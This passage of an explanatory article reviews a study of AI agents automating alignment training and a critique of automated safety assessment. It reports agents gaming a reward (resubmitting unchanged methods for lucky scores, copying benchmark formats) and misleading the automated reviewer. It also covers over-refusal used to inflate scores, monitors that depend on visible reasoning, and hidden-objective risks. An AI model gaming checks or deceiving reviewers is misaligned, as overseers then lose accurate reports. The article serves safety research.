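The researchers first used the hidden benchmark to test the top-ranked method for each failure. This was a true test, because the ranking depended only on the optimised benchmarks. They then compared a few leading methods on the hidden benchmark and chose the best one for the tests with Petri and the larger models. The hidden benchmark was a validation set for that choice, so the chosen method's score on it is slightly inflated. Petri was the final test, because nobody used its results to choose a method.

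### A score that penalises lopsided gains

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 that a method closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents optimised the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n)^(1/n). This counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easy ones. For example, a method that closes 0.4 of each of three gaps scores 0.4, while one that closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0 scores 0, although both have an ordinary average of 0.4.

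The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. An ordinary average of the three would have been about 36%.

The disadvantage of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to noise on the weakest benchmark. If two shares are 0.6 and the third is 0.08, the geometric mean is 0.31. If chance lowers the third to 0.02, the geometric mean falls to 0.19, while the ordinary average falls only from 0.43 to 0.41. A search that keeps the highest of many such scores tends to pick methods that were lucky on their weakest benchmark.

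### Results for the ten failures

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The table also shows how the hidden benchmark differed from the optimised ones. Prompt injection means following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing. Reward hacking means exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants.

| Failure | Gap closed | Hidden benchmark | Size of larger model |
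|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | New dataset of text adventures | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | New dataset with other incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | New dataset in which the model uses tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | New dataset with unfamiliar attacks | 1.8 times, other family |
| Social bias | 60% | New format and occupations | 2 times, other family |
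| Privacy violation | 57% | Another law, from one of the optimised benchmarks | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games, from one of the optimised benchmarks | 4.7 times, other family |
| Hallucination | 40% | New dataset about checking summaries | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | New dataset of science questions | 2 times, other family |
| Sycophancy | 26% | New dataset with repeated pushback from the user | 2 times |

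The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by luck in about one in a thousand studies. In tests with Petri, the chosen methods made the models safer for almost every type of failure and conversation length, and the improvement held on the larger models. Four of those came from a different model family, so it is unlikely that the methods only exploited a quirk of one small model. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

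The methods also make sense. The best one for deception trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. It also trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. The best human proposal for deception also relied on training for consistent answers.

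All the layers test a narrow kind of behaviour, because the researchers required the hidden benchmark and the Petri scenarios to involve the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks. For deception, the mechanism was lying under pressure. The study did not test whether the deception method helps when a model lies because someone instructs it to.

The capability checks were also fairly weak. Each used 200 to 300 questions, and a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, so drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points could pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but together they are good evidence of a real decline, even though some of the methods share an untrained model and so their results are not fully independent. The current version of the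 study adds "largely" to the first version's claim that the methods preserved general capability.

### Whether a higher score meant a safer model

The researchers also chose methods from different parts of the ranking and ran 100 Petri audits on each to check for two failures. The ranking included only methods that had passed the capability checks and improved every optimised benchmark.

| Method | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
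|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked methods made the models much safer than the lowest-ranked methods did, but the top-ranked methods made little further difference. For deception, the top-ranked method did slightly worse than the middle one, though the difference is well within the noise. The lowest-ranked deception method was significantly worse than no training, despite a positive score on the optimised benchmarks.

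Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. Optimising for the benchmarks may bring no further improvement past a certain point, the small models may be close to the safest behaviour they can manage, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. The results do not show the rise and fall seen in the gold-model experiments, but they suggest that a developer should not rely much on differences between high-scoring methods.

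Two further searches support this, in which the agents could train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but under Petri the new method did worse than the original and barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, both methods scored 41%, but the new one was much safer under Petri. Each comparison involves only one pair of methods, so they show that the score can rank good methods wrongly, but not how often.

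### Optimising a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, the researchers gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents in the main study had also optimised, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

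However, this narrow method also closed 69.4% of the gap on the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection, according to a chart in the first version of the study. A researcher who checked it only on that benchmark would have concluded that it worked broadly. This somewhat weakens the evidence from the ten successes on hidden benchmarks, since a single hidden benchmark can resemble the optimised one in unanticipated ways, and it makes the Petri audits an important second check.

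The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three other scores. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, with one score rising and two falling.

That average is hard to interpret because one of its three scores measures how many harmless requests the model still answers, according to a caption in the blog version by Chen and colleagues. A model that refuses more of everything could improve on jailbreaks and still have an average change near zero. But two of the three scores fell for each team, so at least one of the two unseen jailbreak scores must have worsened. The conclusion that these methods did not generalise therefore holds.

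Refusing more was also an easy way to raise a single score. On two of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the gap, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

### Cheating and lucky scores

After the main runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed those the monitor flagged. The review confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each method. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 ranked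 in the top three for the failure it was meant to address. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and the researchers did not select it.

The true rate could be higher, since 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal in its written reasoning that it plans to cheat, but warns that future models may not.

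Luck inflates the best score even when the agents search honestly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that each winning score is the best of roughly 150 and therefore biased upwards. The bias should be smaller than it would be for 150 equally good methods, because the audits show large real differences between the methods. In repeated searches on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, so the search reaches such scores reliably, though each is also the best score from its search. The top-ranked methods' scores on the hidden benchmarks and Petri do not have this bias.

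The bias matters most when comparing the agents with people. The researchers asked 28 experienced safety researchers for training ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures the humans chose to work on, but the humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. Anthropic's announcement compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for the humans, but the agents' figure uses the best result of each search, while the humans' figure is for the average proposal. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers do not treat this as a direct contest and suggest people could refine methods agents find.

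### Petri as both target and test

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some, but not most, of the alignment training Anthropic gave the released model. The agent could only write training data, and its target was a Petri audit covering ten failures at once. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

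Both percentages come from the Petri audit that the agent was optimising. In the main study, a good Petri score was strong evidence because the agents had been working on something else.

| | Small models | Opus 4.8 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the search | Three to five benchmarks | Petri audit |
| Hidden benchmark | One for each failure | None reported |
| Test not used for selection | Petri audit | None reported |
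| Checks for side effects | Mainly separate capability benchmarks | Mainly extra scores from the same audit |

An appendix describes the side-effect checks in more detail, using two similar searches on open-weight models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The audit's judge also rated whether the model refused harmless requests and whether it showed signs of knowing it was being tested. The researchers rejected models that did either measurably more than the untrained model, or that became significantly worse on any of the ten failures. These rules block some easy ways of cheating the audit, but they rely on the same conversations as the main score and mostly on the same judge, so they would miss a weakness in that judge. A model that recognised the test without showing it would also pass. The open-weight searches kept the separate capability benchmarks, but the researchers give no such scores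 for the Opus checkpoint.

These searches also used a more lenient score. Many of the ten failures were already rare, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. The researchers took the geometric mean over the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share of failures that improved. Gains of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 therefore score ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4, the same as an ordinary average. The rule against significant regressions stops a model from getting much worse on one failure, but a model no longer has to improve on all of them to score above zero.

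Optimisation pushed the models to the permitted limits. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of 73 rejected submissions had failed the refusal check. The highest-scoring rejected submission would have closed 48% of the gap, compared with 21.6% for the best that passed. The winner's refusal rating was 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and its confidence interval started at 1.024, exactly the limit. The winner on the larger model passed by 0.001. Both winners probably refuse slightly more than the models they started from, and some of their safety gain may come from that.

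For the Opus checkpoint, selection also makes the gap between 65% and 72% look too small, because the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on this audit, while the released model was not part of the search. Anthropic calls the new dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training has to cover many behaviours that the audit does not measure. Chen and colleagues say that the finding does not apply to overall alignment.

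The main study gives some reason to expect a real improvement, since its methods worked on material that the agents had not optimised. But it tested transfer from benchmarks to Petri, and nobody has published a test in the reverse direction. The researchers could have run one by evaluating the trained checkpoint on new benchmarks, although they would have needed harder questions than those for the small models. They also did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally undergo.

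### What remains hard to automate

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this kind of success does not address the hardest part of alignment research. They imagine a developer using each generation of AI agents to help make the next one safe. Before deploying a new agent, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. They worry that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research do not intend to sabotage it.

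Tasks can be divided into crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise because people can reliably recognise a good answer. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. A safety assessment involves at least two of these harder tasks: judging what benchmark and audit results imply about an agent's behaviour when the stakes are high, and combining many results that may share the same errors.

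The second task can go wrong even if every result is correct. Suppose ten studies each find evidence that is twice as likely if an agent is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption and succeed or fail together, they count as a single study, and the probability falls only to 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be common, because the agents share weights and training data and their human reviewers share biases.

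In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot rely on this, because the first clear sign of an error might be a catastrophe caused by a deployed system. The argument is strongest for failures that are hidden and irreversible. Developers can still learn from deployment when a failure is visible and reversible, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, though users are harmed in the process.

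*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites this argument and describes its task as comparatively safe to automate, because methods are judged on benchmarks fixed in advance. This is a fair answer for the narrow task, since overfitting to one benchmark showed up in the results on others, and no one had to rely on the agents' own account of their success. But people, not the agents, chose those benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each, and decided which behaviours counted as the same failure.

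The layers of evidence are also correlated in the way that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The optimised benchmarks, the hidden benchmark and the Petri scenarios all reflect the same researchers' idea of each failure. Their agreement is good evidence that a small model lies less under pressure, but much weaker evidence about whether a more capable model has a hidden objective. The study also lists failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark as a problem its method cannot address.

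Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for the harder judgements. Developers could train them on related tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need some way to confirm that it did. Or they could split a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but there is no good method yet for recombining parts whose errors are correlated.

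Researchers can start studying both approaches on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training cutoff, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the actual results. They also suggest having non-experts supervise agents on questions that experts can judge reliably, and using the experts' answers to measure how many errors the non-experts miss.
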